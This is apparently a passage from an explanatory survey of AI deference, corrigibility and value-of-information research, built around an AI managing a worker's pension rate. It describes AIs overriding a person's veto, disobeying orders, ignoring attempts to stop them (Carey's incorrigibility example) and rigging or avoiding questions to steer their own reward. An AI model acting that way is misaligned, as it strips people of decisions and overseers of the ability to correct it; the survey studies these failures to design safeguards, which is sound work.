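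The worker's AI could also overrule her more subtly, by making a small rise after she vetoes a large one. With the rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a veto raises the probability of the preference explanation from 0.4 to 2/3. Leaving the rate unchanged is then the best action unless m is above 0.36, in which case the small rise is best. At m = 0.45, making the small rise whenever she vetoed the large one would be worth 7.47, while respecting the veto would be worth 7.2. The AI could reasonably propose the small rise as a new option, but making it without her agreement would not be deference.

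Neth adds that agents which give extra weight to bad outcomes, or use a range of probabilities instead of one, sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. An AI using maximin, for example, ignored the worker's answer once the zero of the preference column had moved.

### Private information and incomparable values

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. In real cases, each may know something the other does not. For example, the worker knows her bills, while the AI may know more about the pension plan's rules. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study an AI and a rational person who share an aim but observe different things.

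In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it would use is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Stopping the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two of them do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth 1.75. An AI can therefore have a reason not to ask even a perfectly rational person, because she cannot see what it sees.

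Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations add nothing to the person's, some optimal plan has the AI always defer to the person, and that if the person's observations add nothing to the AI's, some optimal plan has the AI never defer. When each has information the other lacks, giving the person more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less. This happens because extra information can make new plans possible, and the best new plan may involve deferring less.

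Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, there is again an optimal plan in which it always defers. But if it can communicate only part of what it has observed, adding a single message to its vocabulary can move it from always deferring to almost never deferring. The worker's AI should therefore give her all the relevant facts along with its proposal. Garber and colleagues assume that using the person's attention has no downside and that the game lasts one round, and they leave open how often their odd cases arise in practice.

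*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models an AI that learns from a person before deciding whether to defer to her. She sends the AI her choices between pairs of options, which it uses to estimate how much she values a new option compared with the status quo. Deferring is always optimal if she is rational and the AI is uncertain, and never optimal if she makes random errors and the AI is certain. If she makes errors and the AI is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the model's parameter values. When the model also includes a penalty for asking, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

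In each of 1,000 simulations, an AI saw 30 noisy choices made by a person. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred to her, but AIs that kept some measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. This matters for developers because many machine-learning methods produce only a best estimate.

Besides random errors, Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who cannot tell two options apart when their values are close. The results are similar, although an AI that is certain of her values can still reasonably defer to her if the options differ enough for her to see the difference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had earlier represented an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive, and it is the same reversed planner that made absurd explanations of the worker fit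 her behaviour.

Benavoli and colleagues also allow the person to have several values that she cannot put on one scale, as the worker might with comfort now and security later. The AI can then rank two options only if one is at least as good as the other on every value. Deferring to a rational person is still undominated, but the alternatives may be undominated too, and then the theorem does not determine what the AI should do. They expect such an AI to defer more, because several values are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove it.

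### Obeying or interpreting

An AI that deals with someone for years can learn from her orders and eventually use what it has learned to disobey her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives an AI an order in each of a series of separate decisions. The AI knows which features of an outcome might matter to her but not how much weight she gives each one. It can follow the order or choose another action that it expects her to like better.

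An AI that acts on its average estimate of the weights a person gives her preferences does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys her, if its model of her is correct. The two AIs behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. As the first AI's estimate approaches the true weights, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best she could give. If she is less rational, the AI learns her preferences more slowly but eventually gains more by disobeying her.

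This argument for disobedience does not apply to the worker, because the convergence depends on her errors being random noise of a known form, and errors caused by inertia are not.

Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the AI's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, an AI that ignored some features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. An AI whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. For the worker, a missing feature could be the money she sends to her sister each month. An AI that tracks only her take-home pay and retirement income would treat a veto made for her sister's sake as noise.

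One remedy is an initial period of obedience. The AI follows every order and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often cannot, the AI keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results when the model was missing features and did not worsen later results when it wasn't. The remedy is less useful against a bias like inertia, which the model can easily explain as a preference.

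A more basic error can remove the AI's reason to listen to the person at all. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. She loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average across all cases, which is more than she can gain in the rest.

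Giving her a chance to stop the AI partway does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason to comply. If the developers make compliance automatic, she can achieve an average of 0.9. This still fails in some versions of the example where the AI can avoid situations in which she could tell it to stop. The theorems about deference do not apply to these cases, because they assume that the AI has the right beliefs about what her orders mean. Carey concludes that a person's power to stop an AI should depend on a small component that developers can check, rather than on the AI's entire model of that person being correct.

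*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise separates deference from the pursuit of the task. It proves that no single reward function, summed over time, can satisfy five standard conditions for accepting human correction across a broad class of decision problems. It instead gives the AI several objectives in strict order of priority, so that the task counts only when the safety objectives leave the choice open. An AI that gave the worker's veto this kind of priority would respect it without first checking whether 7.92 was more than 7.2.

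### Her right to decide

The philosophical case for giving a veto this priority does not depend on how well the person chooses. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands that the operation carries little risk and would keep him alive, but he refuses because he thinks it is not worth the risk. Groll assumes that everyone agrees the doctor should not operate, even if she thinks the operation would be good for Bob.

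Groll then distinguishes two ways the doctor might come to respect Bob's refusal. She could weigh his wishes alongside the other considerations about what is good for him and find that they outweigh the rest, which Groll calls treating his will as "substantially decisive". Or she could treat his will as "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the question whatever the balance of those considerations. Groll argues that a doctor who does only the first may disrespect a competent patient, even when she does what he wants because he wants it.

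An AI that defers because 7.92 is more than 7.2 has not accepted that the decision is the worker's, since it would override her if her rate of mistaken vetoes were 0.5. Van Oosterum calls the alternative the "exclusionary strategy", because the person's will excludes reasons about her own good instead of competing with them. An AI following this strategy stops using the decision table once she has decided.

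Groll's later paper, *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), argues that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, so others need authorisation to do so. In his example, Fatima is losing her hearing from loud concerts and wants to borrow Rob's car to go to another. Rob hides his keys to protect her ears. Groll thinks Rob wrongs her by acting for her good without regard to whether she wants the help, even though the car is his and he violates no property right. Presents and surprise parties are usually fine because we can presume that the recipient would welcome them.

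On this view, what the worker has authorised matters more than which explanation is true. The assistant does not wrong her by raising her pension rate if she asked it to set the rate as it saw fit, but it does if she asked it only to pay her bills. It would still wrong her even if she had never thought about the rate and so had made no decision for it to override. In Groll's example, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. She acts paternalistically even though the possibility has never occurred to him and he therefore has no view on it.

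The argument from rights also favours asking for the worker's express agreement over telling her that her rate will go up unless she objects. Telling her works well on the evidential view, because she then gets the higher rate if she does nothing. But if she never opened the message, her silence is poor evidence that she authorised anything. Requiring her agreement helps her less if the mistake explanation is true, so a developer who accepts both reasons for deference has to decide how much of that help to give up to respect her right.

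The strength of this right is disputed. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in John Stuart Mill's defence of individual liberty. The first is that people usually manage their own affairs better than others would, which supports only a presumption against interfering, since there will be exceptions. The second is that free choice has value in itself, but Dworkin thinks that even this allows some interference. If he is right, an appeal to autonomy does not show that the AI must respect every veto, however bad the consequences. But it does mean that the AI needs a better reason to override her than a slightly higher expected value, particularly when that value is calculated from guessed probabilities.

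### When deference keeps a mistake in place

If inertia has kept the worker at 3 percent for eight years, and the same bias leads her to veto an increase, deferring to her will keep her there for a ninth year. Economists who treat choice as the standard of welfare would deny that staying at 3 percent is a mistake, but anyone who takes seriously the possibility that it is one should worry about deferring to her.

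Repeated deference can also mislead the AI. If it asks every year, it might treat each veto as independent evidence, with a probability of 0.9 under the preference explanation and 0.3 under the bias explanation. The probability of the preference explanation would then rise from 0.4 to 0.67 after one veto, 0.86 after two and 0.95 after three. But a bias that caused the first veto will probably cause the next two as well, so the later vetoes, like further months at 3 percent, add much less evidence than this calculation assumes.

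One reply is that the AI should defer only to considered choices. This has some support in the ethics of paternalism. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes "soft" paternalism as the view that we may restrict a person's action for her own good only if she did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way. Giving the person a clear explanation and a week to think might also make her vetoes more reliable, reducing the rate of mistaken vetoes from 0.45 to 0.15. If the rate of correct vetoes stayed at 0.9, the value of deferring at q = 0.4 would rise from 7.2 to 8.64.

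It is hard to decide which choices count as considered. If any influence from status quo bias makes a choice less than voluntary, the AI could override almost anyone. It might also question only the answers it dislikes. Suppose it asks her to reconsider each veto, and she repeats a correct veto with probability 0.9 and a mistaken one with probability 0.5. Asking once more raises the value of deferring from 7.92 to 8.42. But if the AI keeps asking until she gives in, even correct vetoes disappear, and the value falls to 7.2, the same as if it had never asked her at all. A fairer procedure would fix the number of questions beforehand and ask her to reconsider acceptances as well as refusals.

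The AI could instead defer to commitments she made earlier. In January she might agree to save at a higher rate from December. The AI would then have her authorisation, and her inertia would lead her to save more. But she might object in December, perhaps because her rent has gone up, or perhaps because saving more only ever appeals to her when it is months away. Both explanations predict the same objection, so the commitment has only postponed the problem of choosing between them.

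Under a definition by Richard Arneson that Groll quotes, acting against someone's prior commitment can be paternalistic, just as acting against her present will can. Calling one course paternalistic therefore doesn't settle which choice should win. In a related debate about patients with dementia, Ronald Dworkin gives priority to interests that only a competent person can have, while Rebecca Dresser would sometimes set aside a patient's earlier instructions if her present life offers reasonable pleasure. The worker is as competent in December as she was in January, so the case for favouring her earlier self is weaker than it is for those patients. A commitment is easier to defend if she also says in January what would release her from it, such as a rise in rent above a stated amount.

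A third possibility is to require her consent only for irreversible steps. Neth imagines an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. People most want to be asked in cases like this, but an AI that is confident enough in its plan and doubtful enough of their answer would go ahead without asking. A developer therefore has to impose the consent requirement separately instead of expecting it to follow from the AI's uncertainty.

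It is hard to say which of the worker's options are irreversible. If she raises her contribution rate, she can lower it again at the end of the year, but she may not be able to withdraw the extra contributions until she retires. If she stays at 3 percent, she keeps the cash but loses a year of extra saving and the growth on it. An AI that had to ask before doing anything she could not fully undo would also have to ask before leaving her rate alone.

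## Learning more before acting

The AI could also keep the decision for itself and treat what the worker says or does next as evidence. Before changing her rate, it would look for something observable that the two explanations predict differently, such as her answer to a question or her behaviour during a trial. This is worthwhile if the *value of information*, the improvement in the expected outcome from knowing the result before choosing, outweighs the trouble of getting it.

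Suppose the observation has several possible results, and write k for one of them. Then

value of information = Σ P(k) × max E[R(a) | k] − max E[R(a)]

The sum is over the results, and each maximum is over the actions. E[R(a) | k] is the expected value of action a across the explanations after the AI has seen result k, and E[R(a)] is its expected value before the AI sees any result.

### Why free information cannot lower expected value

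For an AI that maximises expected value, this quantity is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in reply to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, then the probability that Eclipse wins given the jockey and the probability given everything we know about the race are both correct. Ayer asked why we should use the second when we bet.

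Good's proof starts with the action that looks best now. If the AI takes that action whatever the observation shows, its expected value stays the same, because the observation only sorts the same possibilities into groups. If the AI instead picks the best action for each group separately, it does at least as well in every group, and so at least as well overall. In symbols, let f(a, k) be the value of action a under each explanation, multiplied by the probability of that explanation together with result k, and summed over the explanations. Then

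Σ max f(a, k) ≥ max Σ f(a, k)

The left side is the expected value of looking first, and the right side is the expected value of acting now. They are equal only if one action is among the best whatever the result. Torsell finds earlier versions of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and Savage's book.

The proof assumes that the observation is free, that making it does not change what the worker wants or how well each action would turn out, and that the AI has precise probabilities and will draw the right conclusion from what it observes. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to choosers with imprecise probabilities, who may refuse free information.

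### Three answers from the worker

Suppose the probability q of the preference explanation is 0.4, and the AI can ask the worker whether to leave her rate alone or raise it. Without asking, the AI would raise the rate a lot, which is worth 7.2. The value of asking depends on how likely she is to say "leave it" under each explanation.

| Kind of answer | Chance of "leave it": preference | Chance of "leave it": mistake | q after "leave it" | q after "raise it" | Value of information |
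|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Uninformative | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |

If an answer shows for certain which explanation is true, the AI leaves the rate alone under the preference explanation and raises it a lot under the mistake explanation. This is worth 9.6, which is 2.4 more than acting at once. Deferring to a worker who always vetoed correctly would also be worth 9.6. No question or series of questions about which explanation is true can do better.

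An answer that is equally likely under both explanations leaves q at 0.4, so it doesn't help the AI decide how to act. Another year of payroll records at 3 percent wouldn't help either.

It is more surprising that the noisy answer is worth nothing, because it does give the AI some information. The worker says "leave it" 72 percent of the time, and q then rises to 0.5. At that point the small and large rises are both worth 6, and leaving the rate alone is worth 5. If she says "raise it", q falls to about 0.14 and the large rise looks even better. The large rise is a best action after either reply, so the AI gains nothing by asking. Torsell says that evidence has positive value unless the set of best actions is the same after every result. This is slightly wrong, because the sets differ here but the answer still has no value, since both sets include the large rise. If a worker held back by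 inertia said "leave it" only 30 percent of the time, the answer would be worth 0.72.

An answer that gives the AI no useful evidence can still be worth having if it gives permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts changes in what the user has authorised among the ways an answer can have value, along with changes in the assistant's beliefs and in the value of its later actions. If the worker says "raise it" when the AI was already going to, the AI does the same thing but now has her agreement.

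An AI using a different decision rule would value the perfect answer differently. Under maximin, only the worse case counts. The worker gets 6 or 12 after a perfect answer, so the guarantee is 6. Without the answer, the guarantee is an average of 5.25 if the AI can use lotteries and 4 if it can't, so the answer is worth 0.75 points in the first case and 2 in the second. Under minimax regret, the answer is worth 3 points, because it removes the 3 points of regret that come with the small rise.

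The noisy answer has value for an AI using maximin. If the AI leaves the rate alone after "leave it" and makes the small rise after "raise it", the worker gets an average of 5.7 under the preference explanation and 6 under the mistake explanation, both better than 5.25. A developer therefore has to choose a decision rule before the AI can tell which questions are worth asking. The developer also has to choose a scale, because doubling the preference column raises the value of the perfect answer at q = 0.4 from 2.4 to 4.2.

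### What could tell the explanations apart

To choose between the explanations, the AI needs an observation on which they differ and a normative assumption that connects the result to what the worker wants. Seeing more of the same behaviour will not help it choose, and even new behaviour becomes part of a longer policy that rival explanations can fit.

The AI could seek evidence from a new environment or a new frame, meaning a different way of presenting the same choice. For example, the pension plan could send her a form with no rate filled in and require her to write one. The planner in the mistake explanation keeps whatever rate is already in place, so it makes no prediction about an empty form. If she writes 3 percent, that favours the preference explanation only if the developer also assumes that inert people choose well when there is no existing rate to keep. That is the normative assumption,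 and someone could reasonably object that an empty form pushes people towards round or virtuous-looking numbers.

An observer learns most from new situations in which the right choice is not obvious. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make a series of yes-or-no decisions without being sure of the facts. For example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c, between 0 and 1, be how bad she thinks it is to treat someone who is not having one, and 1 − c how bad she thinks it is to miss someone who is. Her best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. An observer who knows the probabilities can estimate c by finding the probability at which she starts to treat patients.

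If every case is clear-cut, doctors with different values of c all decide alike, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then find c, however many decisions it uses. When cases are uncertain, the observer can get within ε of c with probability 1 − δ after

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how often cases close to the threshold come up. If the probabilities of a heart attack are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

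This still works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If the observer knows what she ignores, the same formula applies, with p measured on the information she uses. If the observer does not know, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the theorem needs an extra technical condition. The normative assumption is that she errs only by ignoring or misweighing information. If the observer assumes only that her decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, even unlimited data do not determine c.

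The AI could apply this idea by watching what the worker does with a bonus when she doesn't know whether her landlord will raise the rent. Locking the money away would suggest that she worries more about being poor later than about being short of money now. But Laidlaw and Russell assume that people maximise expected value and that the observer knows the probabilities they face. An inert worker might also leave the bonus wherever it was paid.

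Stated reasons are easier to get. If the worker says that she sends money to her sister every month, the AI can check her bank statements. But even if she does send the money, she may be using it as an excuse for not filling in a form. The AI has to assume that the reasons people sincerely give are the ones that matter to them. Laidlaw and Russell also mention the "description-experience gap", which is that people may judge an option differently when they hear it described than when they live with it.

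The AI could also see what the worker chooses after an hour with a financial adviser, but this again assumes that she really wants what she would choose after careful thought.

Response times are weaker evidence. People tend to take longer to choose between options they value about equally, so a slow answer may mean she is torn. A quick "leave it" could mean she is sure of her budget, or that she wants to get rid of the message. Treating the quick answer as evidence for the mistake explanation again requires assuming that a choice made without thought does not express a preference.

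### Trying it and seeing

The table fixes the new rate for a year, but the AI might be able to try one out for three months. Suppose the benefits add up evenly over the year, and the worker asks for her old rate back if and only if she needs the cash. If the AI tries the large rise, then under the preference explanation she goes back to 3 percent for the remaining nine months, and the year is worth 4.5 in total. Under the mistake explanation she keeps the higher rate, and the year is worth the full 12. At q = 0.4 the trial is worth 9.0, close to the 9.6 for a perfect answer.

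The AI could instead try the small rise first, and move to the large one if she does not object. This is worth 5.25 under the preference explanation and 11.25 under the mistake explanation, or 8.85 on average. An AI using expected value would therefore try the large rise. An AI using minimax regret would try the small one, because its largest regret is 0.75, compared with 1.5 for trying the large one.

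*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that makes this kind of comparison. It lists several things the user might mean, predicts how the user would reply under each, and asks a question only if that is worth more than acting at once. If the user can correct it afterwards, it counts the correction as information too. In tests on ambiguous questions, one version of REVOIR asked less when a simulated user could correct its answers, and it needed fewer questions and fewer corrections in total than the other methods compared.

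Corrections are less dependable when the problem is inertia. A worker who needs the cash but is slow with forms would stay silent, and the AI would wrongly conclude that she had wanted to save more. If the higher savings rate ended after three months unless she renewed it, a renewal would be strong evidence that she wants to save, but she might fail to renew either because she needs the cash or because she hasn't got around to the form.

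A trial also assumes that her judgement after living with the higher rate is better than her judgement before, when she might only have got used to having less money. She can lower the rate again afterwards, but she can't fully reverse the extra contributions.

### Choosing the question

An AI that can ask many questions needs a way to choose among them. Some uncertainty does not affect the decision, so trying to reduce uncertainty as much as possible can be wasteful.

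Regan and Boutilier tested this in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", and the AI used minimax regret to choose its policy after each answer. In one method, the AI always asked about the reward with the widest range of possible values. In the other, it gave priority to rewards that mattered to the current policy or to the rival policy against which the current policy's regret was highest.

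The second method found a policy with no possible regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. By then it had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty. The first method removed 84 percent but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources, with 900 combinations of situation and action, the second method asked about only 12 percent of them. A similar method based on maximin asked about 68 percent and did worse. The simulated answers were always correct, and real people's answers would probably be less reliable.

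Asking about options the person would never choose can also be useful. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an agent to book her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. During testing, the agent picks her favourite, a $7 daytime flight without stops, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Asking her to choose between two flights she likes less, a $6 overnight one and an $8 daytime one, reveals the omission. Similarly, the AI could ask the worker whether she would rather save 6 percent or 10 percent, even if she likes 3 percent best.

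Mindermann and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people, using up to 20 questions and 100 new environments. After five questions, choosing among small random sets of reward functions led to better decisions than choosing one from the full set. The results improved further when the questions were those expected to reduce uncertainty the most. However, the method could not learn about a feature missing from the environment used for the questions. Similarly, the worker's AI may see no value in asking about her family if neither of its explanations includes her sister.

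Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two aims. On ambiguous questions, a version of their assistant that tried to reduce uncertainty was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked noticeably more questions. In a second test, assistants planned household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of these preferences when it had seen examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models did not make up the difference by reasoning for longer, and they generally asked for fewer clarifications when they did.

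How much an assistant asks should also depend on what is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty for the user's effort from the value of each question, and stop asking when no question's value exceeds that penalty. One of their tests mixed guessing an animal, which scored 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, which scored 10. Across this and other tests, including flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

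Both methods judge each question by what the AI would do straight after the answer, so they can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose the AI asks the worker two questions, each as noisy as the one in the table, and the errors in her answers are unrelated. Either answer alone is worth nothing. But if she answers "leave it" both times, which happens 54 percent of the time, q increases to 0.6 and the small rise becomes the best action. Together, the questions are worth about 0.32.

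In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found cases where a fact mattered only once other facts were known. They built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an AI had to get missing facts from a person. They measured a fact's importance by the minimax regret of planning without knowing whether it was true. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference by itself, but once the other facts were known, ignoring it could make the plan 14 percent worse.

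They also found facts that sounded important but did not change the best choice. In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best blend the same, so the AI had no reason to ask about it. A change in the price of another ingredient did alter the best blend.

Tang and colleagues tested four language models on tasks that paired relevant facts with similar-sounding irrelevant ones. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 percent of the irrelevant ones. On 17 larger tasks, this difference disappeared, and the best model missed most of the relevant facts despite asking roughly 11 questions per task. When the models received every fact in advance, their first plans were unworkable in 5 to 28 percent of tasks, compared with 58 to 98 percent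 when they had to ask. This suggests that current models are much better at planning than at working out what they need to know.

The study also gives a reason to be careful about results from simulated users. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43 percent of replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated user did this only 7 percent of the time. A real worker may say "no" to a higher rate without mentioning her rent.

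### Attention and delay

Good's theorem covers free information, but questions take time and can be annoying. If irritating the worker with a question counts as a loss of 1 point, a perfect answer is still worth asking for at q = 0.4, but an answer worth 0.72 points is not. Someone has to decide how many points to assign to her irritation, on the same scale used for her pension.

AI assistants have more often asked too few questions than too many. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gave models an average score of 24.2 percent for asking clarifying questions when they should. The newest models at the time scored between 62 and 81 percent, but 12 older ones scored below 10 percent.

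Asking late can be as bad as not asking. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents incomplete instructions for 84 tasks and supplied the missing information at different points, in more than 6,000 runs. In one set, agents that were never told the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40 percent of the tasks. Telling agents the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78 percent, almost as high as if they had known from the start. Telling them 30 percent of the way through raised it to only 50 percent, and by 70 percent telling them brought no improvement.

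Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, until about halfway through the task. If it came near the end, the agents did worse than if they had never received it. In 300 further sessions where models could choose when to ask, one model asked in 52 percent of its sessions and another in 23 percent, on average about halfway through the task. A third never asked. Whether the worker wants more cash or more savings is a question about the goal, so the AI should ask it before making plans that depend on the answer.

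Waiting for her answer can also do harm. If the AI leaves the rate at 3 percent while it waits, it loses 0.4 points a month compared with having a perfect answer at once. If her answer takes six months, the AI does no better than if it had raised the rate a lot without asking. It could instead raise the rate now and lower it again if she says that she needs the cash, which is never worse on average than raising it for the whole year. This is a good reason to act first when an action is easy to undo, provided that she has authorised the AI to change her rate.

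### When the AI can influence the answer

An AI that asks questions may also be able to affect the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. In the paper's main example, a child does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor gets 1.

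If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to end up with, and *uninfluenceable* if the answer depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. For example, if the parents are certain to agree, the child learns what both already think, whichever one it asks.

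Avoiding riggable processes is not quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

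Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the career example in a small grid, where each step lowered the score by 0.1. When an agent already knew that its mother would say "banker", it still walked to her and asked before collecting the money, because only her actual answer could make "banker" its goal. It scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions.

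When an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them. Without an answer, its goal remained an even mixture of the two reward functions, so it could take the money and expect a reward of 4.9. By the parents' standard, it scored −0.1.

The worker's AI could go wrong in the same ways if it treated her answer as determining which column of the table counts. The best outcome is 12 in the mistake column and only 6 in the preference column, so the AI would prefer her to say that she wants to save more. Suppose it could ask "Would you like to be comfortable when you retire?", knowing that she would say yes under either explanation. It would then calculate a certain value of 12, compared with an expected 9.6 from a perfect answer. The actual expected value for her would be 7.2, the same as if it had never asked. If the AI were sure that she would say "leave it", it would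 prefer not to ask, because it would expect 7.2 without her answer and only 6 with it.

An AI that treats her answer as evidence has no such incentive. It knows that she would give the same reply to the leading question under both explanations, so it would learn nothing from asking. More generally, such an AI cannot expect a question to move q in a particular direction. After the noisy question, for example, q is 0.5 with probability 0.72 and 1/7 with probability 0.28, which averages to the original 0.4.

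This depends on her having a preference that the AI's question does not change. If she has never thought about saving, a conversation about old age may create one. As a general remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the agent's goal on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. For example, an agent could be told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

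In the grid experiments, the fixed behaviour was to ask the mother, so her opinion became the correct one by definition. With the remedy in place, the agent stopped asking pointless questions and avoiding unwelcome answers. A developer could similarly tell the worker's AI to aim for what the worker would say if a particular adviser asked her a particular question on a particular day. The AI would then gain nothing by changing the wording. But if the worker's answer depends on the adviser or the wording, the developer determines her answer by choosing them.

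Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. So if an AI must not influence what it learns, its developer has to settle in advance what will count as the worker's preference. That makes it harder to allow for her changing her mind in ways nobody foresaw.

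## How cautious reward-learning algorithms perform

An AI that learns from demonstrations may have to plan for thousands of reward functions, rather than the two columns in the worker's table. It watches a person do a task, works out which reward functions would explain their behaviour, and then has to act in situations the person never demonstrated. Researchers have tried worst-case, average and mixed rules, mostly in small simulated worlds. Most of their methods guard against mistakes about what the person wants but assume a fixed model of how the person decides.

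### Planning for the worst reward function

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated learning from a demonstrator as a game against an opponent who chooses the reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Let μ(π) be the average amount of each feature that a policy π produces, μ_E the amount that the demonstrator produced, and w the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The AI looks for the policy that achieves

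max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E)

This is maximin applied to the AI's margin over the demonstrator. The opponent puts all the weight on the feature where the AI compares worst, so the AI must do reasonably well on every feature. Copying the demonstrator gives a margin of zero whatever the weights, so the AI's policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's under every reward function the method allows. In 2008, Syed, Bowling and Schapire showed how to find such a policy with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

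The guarantee is less useful when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Suppose the features are the worker's cash now and her income in retirement. Any rise in her savings rate reduces her cash now, so the opponent puts all the weight on that feature and the AI leaves the rate alone. The AI could still move her savings to the cheaper fund, since that reduces neither feature. But it would never correct a mistake if doing so reduced either feature.

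In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, for cases where a person writes down a reward function instead of demonstrating a task. The AI treats the function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind, and plans cautiously elsewhere. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe how a robot that plans this way completely avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava. They think this is too cautious for a robot that vacuums carpets, though a self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard.

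Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for the policy that performs best under the worst reward function consistent with an expert's behaviour. They scored each policy by its own value, not by how much it outperformed the expert. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) write in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this method has to solve the whole planning problem hundreds of times, which in effect limits it to small, simple environments.

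### Conditional value at risk

Brown and colleagues wanted a rule between the average and the worst case. Their method, called BROIL after the initials of the paper's title, starts with a probability for each reward function. The value of a policy then depends on which reward function is true, and *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average value over the worst part of the distribution. At a risk level α of 0.95, it is the average over the worst 5 percent. If X is the value of the policy, then

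CVaR(X) = max over σ of [σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α)]

The best σ is the cut-off between the bad outcomes and the rest, and the second term is the average shortfall below σ among the bad outcomes.

For the worker, with a probability of 0.4 on the preference explanation, the CVaR of each action is as follows.

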